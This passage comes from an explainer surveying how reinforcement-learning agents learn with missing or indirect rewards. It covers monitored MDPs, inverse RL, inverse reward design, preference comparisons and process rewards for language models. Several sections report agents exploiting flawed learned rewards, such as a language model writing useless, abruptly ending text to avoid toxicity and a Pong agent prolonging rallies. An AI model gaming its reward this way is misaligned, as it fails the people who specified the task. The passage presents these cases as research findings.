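where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, β is the threshold, and D limits the average number of steps needed to reach a goal. This share shrinks to zero, but the agent still tries every pair infinitely often. The proof needs a truthful monitor, an environment in which the agent can get from anywhere to anywhere else, and some way of seeing each reward.

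The experiments used small grids with a coin worth 1 and distracting coins worth 0.1. In some versions, the monitor hid non-zero rewards half the time. In others, the agent saw rewards only if it asked for them at a penalty, pushed a button, found whichever expert was available, or completed a penalized sequence of actions. Over 100 runs per setting, this method was the only one of six that found the best policy in the large majority of runs in every setting. Plain optimism was best when the agent saw every reward and its moves always worked, but hiding rewards at random was enough to make an agent using it settle on bad policies.

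To be reliable, the method has to try everything, including actions the agent has already seen to be terrible. By its millionth step, a cleaning robot with a threshold of 1 would have thrown a phone in the bin about 14 times in every state where it could. That is harmless in a simulated grid but not in an office. The method also needs one successor function per pair, so 1,000 pairs require a million table entries.

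### Rewards that never appear

The guarantee also fails if even one reward is always hidden. Kazemipour and colleagues consider every task that would look identical to the agent, with the same transitions, monitor and visible rewards. The problem is solvable if there is only one such task. It is unsolvable if there are several, because they differ only in their hidden rewards and the agent cannot learn from any amount of experience which one it is in.

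Mohammedalamen and Bowling define solvability slightly differently. They call a problem solvable if a single policy is optimal for every task that fits what the agent can observe. A hidden reward in an unavoidable state then doesn't make a problem unsolvable, because it adds the same amount whatever the agent does. They call a problem hopeless if every policy is optimal for some task that fits, as when the agent never sees any reward.

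For unsolvable problems, Kazemipour and colleagues aim for the minimax-optimal policy, which is the best policy if every permanently hidden reward has the lowest possible value. The designer has to specify that value, and the choice can change the policy. With a worst possible reward of −0.05 rather than −1, the cable robot would drop cables down the chute, because shelving them lowers the reward by 0.1.

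Pessimism creates a problem of its own. A reward that the agent will see one time in twenty looks at first just like a reward that it will never see, so a pessimistic agent may give up too early. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, deals with this by running two kinds of episode. (The letters stand for "model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus".)

In an "optimise" episode, the agent builds a model of the environment and the monitor from its averages so far. It adds a bonus to each uncertain quantity, proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of relevant observations. It then follows the best policy in this model. For an environment reward, N counts only the tries on which the agent saw the reward. If the agent has never seen the reward, the model assigns it the lowest possible value.

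In an "observe" episode, the agent ignores the task and tries state-action pairs whose reward it has never seen. Its bonus for each pair is a high estimate of the chance that the next try will reveal the reward. After n failures this estimate is 1 − e^(−b/n), where b is a setting. With b = 3, it is 0.95 after one failure, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred, so the agent keeps trying a pair for a while and then gradually stops. In practice, the number of observe episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes.

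The algorithm comes with a guarantee. With high probability, the agent's policy is within ε of minimax-optimal on all but about

|S| |A| H / ( ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ )

steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. H is the longest episode, and ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. If the agent sees some reward only 5% of the time, the bound is 20 times larger than if it always saw every visible reward. Kazemipour and colleagues show that in simple bandits this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable. The bound is far too loose to predict training times, since at γ = 0.99 the factor (1 − γ)⁵ alone multiplies it by ten billion.

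One test of Monitored MBIE-EB used a grid with a treasure chest worth 1, gold worth 0.1, a snake worth −10, and several cells worth −10 whose reward was never shown. A button turned on monitoring at a penalty of 0.2 per step. The algorithm learned to reach the chest while avoiding the cells with hidden penalties, even when the button revealed rewards only 5% of the time. It needed 30% fewer steps when it was given a model of the monitor in advance.

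Directed Exploration-Exploitation kept entering the hidden cells because its estimates of their rewards started at random values and were never corrected. Kazemipour and colleagues note that it would eventually have learned the right policy with low starting values, so this part of the comparison depends on a setting that is easy to change. Monitored MBIE-EB did better on 43 of the 48 benchmarks from Parisi and colleagues' paper and about equally well on the other five.

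### Carrying rewards over to new situations

Both algorithms count how often the agent has tried each pair, which is impractical in a large environment. The plant-watering room has more than 10^18 states, so the robot will hardly ever see the same one twice. Mohammedalamen and Bowling use neural networks instead. Their reward model receives the state of the environment and the action but not the state of the monitor, so its predictions can't depend on whether anyone is watching.

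This is why their robot could water plants correctly in the unmonitored right half of the room. The problem is still formally unsolvable, because nothing the robot saw ruled out watering being bad there.

*Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* tackled a similar problem in 2016 with simulated robots. One robot, for example, learned with rewards to get around a low obstacle and then practised on a higher one without them. The obvious approach is to fit a reward model where rewards are visible and use it everywhere. The paper's method, S3G, works differently:

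1. It trains a policy in the environments with visible rewards.
2. It treats that policy's own runs as demonstrations of good behaviour.
3. It looks for a reward function that makes those runs likely compared with the robot's attempts in the new environments, assuming that the probability of a run is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.
4. It improves the policy in the new environments using this reward function, and repeats the last two steps.

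The table shows success rates for three of the four tasks.

| Task | Policy from step 1 only | Reward model | S3G | True reward everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting around an obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Reaching with an arm of varying mass | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Jumping over a wall | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

S3G did better than training on the true reward on two tasks, apparently because the inferred reward gave the robot more guidance along the way. The results are averages of only three runs, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable. Because S3G infers the reward from what the first policy does, it can't learn about anything that never affected that policy's behaviour, such as an object found only in the new environments.

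### Learning from records with missing rewards

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out. Medical records, for example, list treatments in detail but often lack a good measure of the outcome. *Generalized Linear Markov Decision Process* uses the records of 4,295 people with multiple sclerosis, divided into six-month periods. In any given period, between 37% and 44% of the patients with at least one disability score on record had no score. Another 40 patients had no scores at all.

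Suppose n recorded runs have rewards and N have none. With constants and logarithms left out, the policy that the paper's method learns falls short of the best one by at most

√( d_r H² / n ) + √( (d_r + d_p)² H⁴ / (n + N) )

Here H is the number of steps in a run, and d_r and d_p are the numbers of features used to predict rewards and transitions. Adding runs without rewards reduces the error from transitions, but the error from rewards depends only on n, the number of runs with rewards. Halving the reward error takes four times as many runs with rewards.

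When rewards are missing at individual steps, the guarantee needs two further assumptions. First, the chance of seeing a reward may depend on the state and action but not on the reward itself. This assumption would fail if patients missed appointments because they had become too ill to travel. Second, every state-action pair in the records must have some minimum chance of showing its reward, so the guarantee does not cover permanently hidden rewards either.

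A cruder approach is to enter zero for every missing reward. Zhang, Chaudhari and Castro da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, note that this can be surprisingly effective. They assume that rewards are never negative, so zero is the worst possible value and entering it is pessimistic. This differs from the case of the robot that threw cables down the chute, because the robot could only earn zero or less by using the chute, which made zero the best possible value.

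A more refined form of pessimism is to train a reward model and subtract a margin wherever labels are scarce:

cautious reward = max( 0, estimate − α × uncertainty )

*Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies caution only to the reward, not to the transitions or the estimated returns, which makes the method much simpler.

### Choosing which records to label

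Sometimes people can add only a few reward labels to old records. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) study which states to label when the budget doesn't cover all of them. Choosing five of 50 states gives 2,118,760 possible sets. Adding one state at a time, always the one that most improves the resulting policy, takes only 240 comparisons and often comes close to the best set. However, each comparison requires the true average return of a policy, so the method itself needs a lot of feedback.

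The most useful labels either kept the agent on a good path or helped it get back to one after a wrong turn.

Zhang and colleagues train a reward model on the labels and derive a limit on how far the final policy can fall short. Part of this limit depends only on the records, so labels can't change it. The rest depends on how uncertain the reward model is about the state-action pairs that an optimal policy would visit. Nobody knows the optimal policy in advance, so their method, SURE, uses the current policy as a guide. It requests labels for uncertain rewards on the way to states that currently look valuable. With few labels, SURE performed nearly as well as an agent that had all of them.

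The limit makes no exception for uncertainty about unavoidable states, even though that uncertainty can't affect the choice of policy. In the long-Y, SURE might therefore use labels on the corridor, which the rule from Krueger and colleagues would skip.

### Language models with few correct answers

Recent work applies the same idea to language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers questions and receives a reward when its answer matches a known correct one. Models can generate answers easily, but people have to supply the correct ones. When no correct answer is available, a common substitute is to reward the model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. This works if the majority is right, but it reinforces mistakes that the model makes consistently.

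Knowing the correct answers to a few questions helps a great deal. *TraPO* (2025) uses questions with known answers to decide which of the model's own judgments to trust on the rest, and it performed nearly as well as full supervision with 10% of the labels. In *GeoMin*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) also used 10% of the labels and beat models trained on all of them. Their method compares the model's internal features on correct and incorrect answers, then uses the difference to estimate how reliable the model's judgments are on unlabelled questions. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) uses active learning to choose which questions to send to annotators.

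## Inferring the reward from what people do

The methods so far need somebody to supply a few rewards or correct answers. People also reveal what they want by how they act, without rating anything. A robot that sees someone walk round a carpet instead of across it has some evidence that the carpet matters.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning takes somebody's behaviour and a model of how the environment responds to actions, and infers a reward function that would explain the behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way, from a reward function to behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) presented the first machine-learning algorithms for the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to build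 agents that do well at a task.

If an agent copies what a person does in each situation, one small error can put it in a situation the person never showed it, where it is more likely to make another. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the bound on what a copying agent loses grows with the square of the task's length. A reward function also carries over to new places. A rule like "keep off the carpet" still applies in a different office, where the person's original route is useless.

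Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Suppose that rewards depend only on the state, and that a₁ stands for whatever the person does in each state. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives the condition, which must hold for every other action a:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each state, and P₁ and Pₐ are the tables of transition probabilities under a₁ and a. The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the return from each state if the person keeps taking a₁. The condition requires that taking a₁ be at least as good as taking a once and then going back to a₁.

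Many reward functions pass this test. A reward of zero everywhere always passes, because it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell choose among the candidates by preferring rewards that are small and mostly zero, and that make the person's action much better than the next best one. These preferences are sensible, but the person's behaviour gives no evidence for them. A standard technique, linear programming, can efficiently find the reward that best satisfies them.

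The condition also does not allow for mistakes. If someone cuts across the carpet once because they are late, the condition rules out every reward function under which the detour is better.

### Allowing for mistakes

Much later work assumes instead that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but not always. The probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

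P(path | R) = exp( β R(path) ) / Σ exp( β R(path′) )

The sum runs over all the paths the person could have taken. The number β describes how reliably they pick better paths. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best path.

Suppose a robot watches someone cross a room with a carpet in the middle. If the carpet matters, the long way round is worth −2 and the short way across is worth −5. If it doesn't matter, they are worth −2 and −1. With β = 1, the probability of taking the long way is

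- e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁵) = 0.953 if the carpet matters
- e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻¹) = 0.269 if it doesn't.

If the robot starts with even odds that the carpet matters, one detour raises the probability to 0.953 / (0.953 + 0.269) = 0.78, and a second raises it to 0.93.

Walking across the carpet is stronger evidence about whether someone cares about it than going round it. Someone who doesn't care still goes round about a quarter of the time, but someone who does care walks across only 5% of the time. After two detours, a single crossing lowers the probability that the person cares from 93% to 45%.

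These figures depend on β. At β = 0.1, one detour raises the robot's probability from 50% to only 55%, while at β = 5 it raises it to over 99%. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward, so the designer has to choose β with the scale of the rewards in mind.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a reason for using exponentials. Many probability distributions are possible if we assume only that a person's choices are worth, on average, a fixed amount ε less than the best option. The Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy of these, which means it assumes nothing further, and a smaller ε corresponds to a larger β. This makes it a reasonable default, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

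### The Bayesian version

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to the single actions that make up a longer task. An action's immediate reward isn't enough to explain it, since the first step of a detour achieves nothing by itself. They use Q*(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards:

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp( α Q*(s, a) )

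Here α has the same role as β. Multiplying these probabilities over all the actions the agent saw, and then by a prior over reward functions, gives the posterior. The prior can include general knowledge about the task. If the task is to reach a goal, most states probably have low rewards and a few have high ones. In an adventure game, two situations that differ only in whether a door is locked probably have similar rewards.

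There are too many possible reward functions to check one by one, so Ramachandran and Amir's program samples them. At each step it generates a small change to its current reward function. If the change makes the function more probable, the program accepts it. Otherwise it accepts the change with a probability equal to the new function's posterior probability divided by the old one's. Over time the program visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average of the functions it visits estimates the average reward function under the posterior.

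Tests of the Bayesian method used random tasks with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect expert. One was a Q-learning agent that had not quite finished learning, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm and produced better policies.

Ramachandran and Amir also prove that an agent minimises its expected loss by acting on the average reward function. If p is the probability that the carpet matters, the short way has an average reward of −1 − 4p, so the robot should go round whenever p is above 25%. A robot that started with p at 10% would walk straight across, but after seeing one person go round, it would raise p to 28% and go round too. The proof assumes that the agent, unlike the sandwich drone, cannot learn any more as it acts.

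Multiplying the probabilities of separate actions is valid only if the person follows a fixed policy, so it isn't valid for people who are still learning how to do a task or what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies this case and points out that earlier methods for handling imperfect people assumed their behaviour stays the same over time.

### The maximum-entropy version

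*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applies the exponential to whole paths. It assumes that a path's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns. If an agent's average feature totals match the expert's, so does its average return, whatever the weights are. This is why *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) could guarantee performance close to the expert's even if its algorithm never recovers the expert's reward function.

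Many different mixtures of paths have the same feature totals, however. Ziebart and colleagues pick the one with the highest entropy, which favours no path over another except as far as the totals require. It has the Boltzmann form:

P(path) ∝ exp( θ · f )

where f lists the path's feature totals and θ lists their weights. To fit the weights, the algorithm compares the totals in the data with the totals the model predicts. If drivers use the interstate more than the model predicts, the weight on interstate miles goes up.

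The two versions can assign different probabilities to the same routes. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share a road before they split. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action model divides the probability at each junction, so it gives one half to the separate route and one quarter to each of the other two. It gives the routes different probabilities on the way back from B to A, because the junctions come in a different order.

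Ziebart and colleagues tested both on real drivers. They collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and about 13,000 trips. After discarding trips that were too short, circular or noisy, they fitted 22 features on a fifth of the rest. They then predicted the routes of the remaining 7,403 trips from their start and end points.

| Model | Distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
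|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Action by action | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Most of the improvement in distance came from learning the drivers' preferences at all. Using the maximum-entropy model instead of the action-by-action model added only 1.5 percentage points.

### One formula for many kinds of evidence

People also push robots out of the way, switch them off and arrange rooms to suit themselves. Jeon and colleagues treat all of these as choices, which they call reward-rational choices, and use one formula for them:

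P(c | R) = exp( β R(ψ(c)) ) / Σ exp( β R(ψ(c′)) )

The sum runs over the choice set, which contains everything the person could have done. The grounding function ψ translates each option into a path for the robot, because the reward function scores paths and can't directly score an option such as a shove. If an option corresponds to several paths, the formula uses their average reward.

| What the person does | Choice set | What each option means for the robot |
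|---|---|---|
| Compares two clips | The two clips | The path in the clip |
| Demonstrates the task | Every path they could have shown | That path |
| Pushes the robot | Every push they could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Staying put from then on, or finishing the planned path |
| Leaves the room in some state | Every state the room could be in | The past human activity that would lead to that state |

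For example, suppose the robot is about to cross the carpet and its owner switches it off. Standing still is worth −3, because the robot never reaches the other side. Crossing is worth −5 if the carpet matters and −1 if it doesn't, as before. With β = 1, the owner presses the switch with probability 0.88 if the carpet matters and 0.12 if it doesn't, so a 50% probability that the carpet matters rises to 88%. If the owner instead watches and lets the robot cross, it falls from 50% to 12%. This second update would be a mistake if the owner was out of the room, because then the owner didn't choose to do nothing.

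We can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods, each calculated with its own β. Starting from even odds, one detour and one press of the switch together raise the probability to 96%.

A robot can learn about people's preferences from the state of a room, even if it has never seen anyone there. Jeon and colleagues describe a goal that people can reach either by a paved path or over a carpet. If the carpet is spotless, people have probably been avoiding it, and the robot should too.

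The formula also changes how a robot interprets feedback that looks like a plain score. Studies have found that people reward or punish a learner according to whether it did better or worse than they expected. Jeon and colleagues therefore interpret a −1 as a preference for the path the person expected over the path the robot took. A robot that recorded it as a reward of −1 might conclude that decent work was harmful. Instructions can be interpreted in a similar way. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have told it to stand still, so the robot can infer that the person wants something else.

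The robot often has to guess which options the person had. If it didn't detect a table blocking the shorter route, it will wrongly infer that the person preferred the longer one.

Jeon and colleagues also tested two kinds of request, demonstrations and comparisons, in small simulated grids. The learner made ten requests, each time choosing the one that should leave the fewest plausible reward functions. Demonstrations were more useful at first, because a single demonstration shows that one path is better than all the alternatives. Comparisons became more useful later, when the learner had to make finer distinctions. Using both gave better results than demonstrations alone and took fewer requests than comparisons alone.

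### A written reward function as evidence

Writing a reward function is also something people do, and they write it with particular situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) give the example of Alice, an engineer whose robot has to reach a target across dirt and grass. She writes a reward function that favours dirt over grass. She doesn't anticipate lava, so her function doesn't penalise it, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive into it.

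Inverse reward design treats Alice's function as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she was more likely to write a given function if it would lead to good behaviour in the environment she was thinking of:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp( β E[ w* · φ(ξ) ] )

Here w̃ is the list of weights Alice wrote, w* is the list of true weights, and M̃ is the environment she had in mind. The average is over the paths ξ the robot would take in M̃ if it followed w̃, and φ(ξ) lists the feature totals of each path, such as the number of grass squares.

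If M̃ contains no lava, every path in it has a lava total of zero, so the true weight on lava drops out of the formula and the robot's beliefs about lava don't change. If M̃ had contained lava and Alice had still written a function that sent the robot through it, that would have been evidence that she didn't mind lava.

An exact calculation would require solving a planning problem for every function Alice might have written. One approximation that takes less computation is to work out how the robot would behave in M̃ under the function she actually wrote, pretend that she demonstrated this behaviour β times, and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

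Knowing that it is uncertain about lava doesn't protect the robot if it acts on the average. If lava is as likely to be good as bad, the possibilities cancel out and lava looks harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a risk-averse planner. The robot draws several sets of weights wᵢ from its posterior and chooses the path that maximises

Σ min wᵢ · φ(s)

The sum is over the states s on the path, and the minimum is over the sets of weights. If three sets of weights give lava rewards of −2, 0 and +2, the robot counts each lava square as −2 and goes around the lava unless the detour has a lower total reward. The planner worked less well when it took a single minimum for the whole path, probably because one set of weights then has to give pessimistic rewards for every kind of terrain at once.

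A worst-case planner also needs a sensible zero point for each feature. Adding a constant to a feature everywhere doesn't affect an agent that maximises the average, but it can change which path looks safest in the worst case. The best results came from measuring features relative to their average in the environment Alice had in mind.

The experiments used grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 sensor readings for each square. Alice's function gave +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The robot estimated these rewards either directly from the readings, using a linear formula fitted to 1,000 samples, or by first classifying each square as dirt, grass or target.

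Robots that used inverse reward design and the risk-averse planner drove into lava on fewer runs than robots that followed Alice's function literally. With the linear formula, they did about as well as in easier versions with a lava detector. The classifier made the task much harder for every method because it had a fair chance of misclassifying at least one lava square as the target.

The experimenters set Alice's function themselves, so the results don't show how well the method handles real designers' mistakes. Like other worst-case methods, the planner is too cautious, and would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should use its uncertainty to ask the designer further questions.

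### What each kind of evidence costs people

All of these sources take less of people's time than scoring every step. The taxi drivers did nothing beyond their normal work. Scoring each second of their 3,000 hours of driving, at five seconds per score, would have taken about 15,000 hours. A spotless carpet takes no extra time either, because people keep it clean for their own reasons.

Pushing a robot or switching it off takes a few seconds, and people do it only when something is going wrong, but someone has to be watching. Comparing two behaviors is about as quick. A demonstration takes as long as the task and requires someone who can do it. A reward function may take an expert hours to write and test, but after that it supplies a reward for every step.

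All of this evidence is less direct than a score, though. A person who scores a step has judged that step, but the robot can learn from a detour only if its assumptions about the person are roughly right.

### Language models

A language model can do the inferring itself. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the reward function as a Python program. The method works as follows:

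1. The model looks at states from expert runs and from random ones, and writes several programs meant to give the expert states higher rewards.
2. The method tests how well each program separates the two groups.
3. It shows the model the states that a program scored badly and asks for a revised version.
4. It keeps the best programs and repeats the last two steps.

People can read the finished program and check what it rewards. Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on a set of maze tasks, giving it eight expert runs per task. They gave 2,000 per task to GAIL, an older method that trains a neural network to tell expert behaviour from the agent's. On a task that involved opening two doors, agents trained on GRACE's rewards succeeded every time, compared with 37% of the time for GAIL. On eight of nine selected tasks, GRACE's agents did at least as well as agents trained on the true reward. On the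 ninth, they succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% with the true reward.

A program supplied the expert runs in the mazes. For tasks in a phone's clock app, such as setting a timer, the method used 8 to 12 human demonstrations per task. The method did less well when the state was a long list of numbers. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL scored higher with 200 expert runs.

People who train language models often have example answers as demonstrations, and they usually train the model to reproduce them. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) also infer a reward from the examples. They describe each answer by eight features, including its helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length. They then train a simple classifier to distinguish the example answers from the model's own, and use its score as the reward.

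In the main test, a small model trained to copy 4,000 examples beat its original version 79.0% of the time, excluding ties. Further training on the inferred reward raised this to 85.8%. Training it directly on rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness instead lowered it to 73.8%, so the examples apparently contained useful information about how to balance the features. Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote the examples, and another language model judged the answers. The result is therefore better evidence that the method can imitate a stronger model than evidence that it can recover what people want.

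Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, try to infer the goals of language models from the text they produce. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then tried to recover that reward from pairs of texts, one from the trained model and one from the original. For the likelihood, they used the Boltzmann formula with two options. They divided the pairs into five batches and used the posterior after each batch as the prior for the next.

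The researchers tested the inferred reward by training the original model on it. With the reward from the first batch alone, the model learned to write repetitive, off-topic text that ended abruptly, which avoided toxic words but made the text useless. With the rewards from later batches, the model stayed fluent, and its toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. The method was less accurate in a separate test on helpfulness, where the inferred reward ranked about 73% of the pairs correctly.

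## Estimating step-by-step reward from a few judgements

People can also judge behaviour directly, for instance by comparing two clips. They judge only a small sample, and each judgement covers a whole clip or answer, so a reward model has to supply the rewards for single steps. The model is usually a neural network trained to predict people's judgements.

### From comparisons to step rewards

The network outputs an estimated reward r̂(s, a) for each state-action pair. Nobody tells it what these numbers should be. It learns only from comparisons, using a formula that connects the two:

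P(clip 1 preferred) = exp( Σ r̂ in clip 1 ) / [ exp( Σ r̂ in clip 1 ) + exp( Σ r̂ in clip 2 ) ]

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to estimate scores from paired comparisons. It is also the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. If the step rewards in clip 1 add up to 2 and those in clip 2 add up to 1, a person prefers clip 1 with probability e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73.

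Training adjusts the network so that the formula gives a higher probability to the choices people made. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if they pick clip 2.

A single mistake by the judge could produce a large loss under this formula. If one clip has 10 more reward than the other and the person chooses the wrong one, the loss is 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The probability of any choice then never falls below 5%, and the same mistake produces a loss of 3.

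The prediction depends only on the difference between the clips' total rewards, as with chess ratings, so clips worth 102 and 101 also give 0.73. If all clips are equally long, adding a constant to the reward of every step changes no prediction, so comparisons can't determine which reward counts as zero. This would matter if the robot could end its night early. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to average zero. They also removed early endings from their tasks, both for this reason and because an episode that stops when the robot falls over reveals that falling is bad.

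The formula also doesn't determine how a clip's total divides among its steps. Suppose a clip worth 2 shows the robot picking up a wrapper and then binning it. Step rewards of (1, 1) and (2, 0) fit the comparison equally well, but they can lead to different behaviour. Under (2, 0), the robot earns nothing for binning the wrapper, so if dropping things carries no penalty, it would earn more by dropping the wrapper and picking it up again. More comparisons help only if some of the clips show one step without the other.

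### Learning games and backflips from comparisons

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues showed that this approach could work for tasks as complex as Atari games. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The agent acted, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy to increase the predicted reward.
2. A program picked pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and sent them to a person.
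3. The reward model trained on all the comparisons so far.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a robot walk, an agent trained from 700 human comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, which always favoured the clip with the higher true reward, the agent did slightly better than with the true reward, possibly because the reward model assigned reward to behaviour that usually comes before a true reward, which makes the task easier to learn.

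The results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 3,300 simulated comparisons, the agents matched or came close to agents trained on the game score in BeamRider and Pong. In Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but still scored lower. Human comparisons were usually about as useful as the same number of simulated ones, or slightly less useful. In Q*bert the agent with human judges never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent with human judges beat the agent trained on the score. An agent that starts by driving at random rarely overtakes another car, so it can learn little from the score, but the judges rewarded any progress towards passing a car. Each result with human judges comes from a single run.

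The method also worked where no reward function existed. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

The judging had to continue throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies. The early clips couldn't show this behaviour because the agent hadn't learned it yet.

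Comparing clips worked much better than comparing single frames, which would have required many more comparisons for the same result. On the robotics tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from the clips' true total rewards, probably because the totals varied so much. In Atari, neither was consistently better.

The judging for one game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, close to the cost of the computing. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns on tasks like these. Saving labels is worth more when the judges are doctors or mathematicians, whose time is more expensive.

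### Adding demonstrations

A comparison conveys at most one bit of information, so someone who makes one every five seconds provides at most 720 bits an hour. Comparisons also can't help with behaviour the agent never produces. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) dealt with both problems by starting from demonstrations. The agent first learned to copy an expert's play, then improved using a reward model trained on comparisons. In some experiments, the program also created comparisons automatically by pairing clips of the expert with clips of the agent's early play and marking the expert's as better.

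Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play on nine Atari games. They mattered most in games that require a lot of exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where agents made no progress from comparisons alone. With demonstrations and about 1,000 comparisons, agents did better than pure imitation in seven of the nine games. They outplayed the expert in Pong and Enduro, although the demonstrations did harm in Enduro because the expert was rather poor.

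Most of these experiments used simulated judges. Agents trained on real people's judgements did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. People tended to favour clips in which the agent seemed likely to make progress, and some agents got stuck repeating those movements without achieving anything. Favouring such clips had helped in Enduro.

### Dividing one verdict among many steps

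One approach to this problem, known as credit assignment, is return redistribution, which divides an episode's total reward among its steps. For the night on which the robot earned −6, the simplest split gives each of its five actions −1.2. That is too low for the trip back to the dock, but the error partly averages out over many nights, because the robot returns to its dock on good and bad nights alike but bins phones only on bad ones. A second night that was identical except for the phone would earn +4 and show that binning the phone caused the low total, but nights rarely differ in just one way.

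In *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) split a clip's predicted total reward unevenly across its steps using a world model, a network that predicts what happens next. Their world model is a transformer, so it assigns an attention weight to each earlier step when it makes a prediction. They assume the steps with high weights are the ones a person would notice when judging the clip. They multiply the clip's predicted total by each step's weight to get a target for that step. For example, a two-step clip with a predicted total of 2 and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 has targets of 1.4 and 0.6. They then train the reward model to fit the comparisons while staying close to the targets.

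On simulated robot tasks, this method reached success rates of at least 80% with as little as half the feedback that earlier methods needed. It averaged a 66% success rate on a set of robot-arm tasks, compared with 56% for the best alternatives. On a window-opening task, it did better with 20% of the labels wrong than the method it builds on did with none wrong. An equal split helped less, and the agent learned nothing from the targets without comparisons.

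All the labels came from a program that added up true rewards, so the experiments don't test whether people attend to the same steps as the world model. The targets are also flawed because attention weights are never negative, which gives every step's target the same sign as the total. On the night with the phone, even binning a wrapper would get a negative target, and the comparisons would have to correct it.

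### Outcome and process rewards for language models

The same difficulty arises when a language model solves a mathematics problem in ten steps. An outcome reward model scores the whole solution, often from the final answer alone, while a process reward model scores each step. Outcome rewards can reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and they penalise nine good steps along with one bad one.

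Having experts label every step is expensive. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a common substitute, in which a model finishes the solution many times from a given step and the step's score is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer. If six of eight succeed, the step scores 0.75. People then need to supply only final answers, but at eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution requires 80.

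The resulting labels are also noisy, because they measure whether the model can still succeed after a step, not whether the step is correct. A mistake can get a high score if a strong model later fixes it, and a correct step can get a low score if a weak model fails afterwards. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) corrects such labels using the reward model's own confidence, which improved the detection of wrong steps by up to 27 percentage points.

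Other methods use no step labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls these implicit process reward models. One way is to design an outcome model whose output for an unfinished answer can be read as an estimate of the return. The reward for a step is then the change in that estimate.

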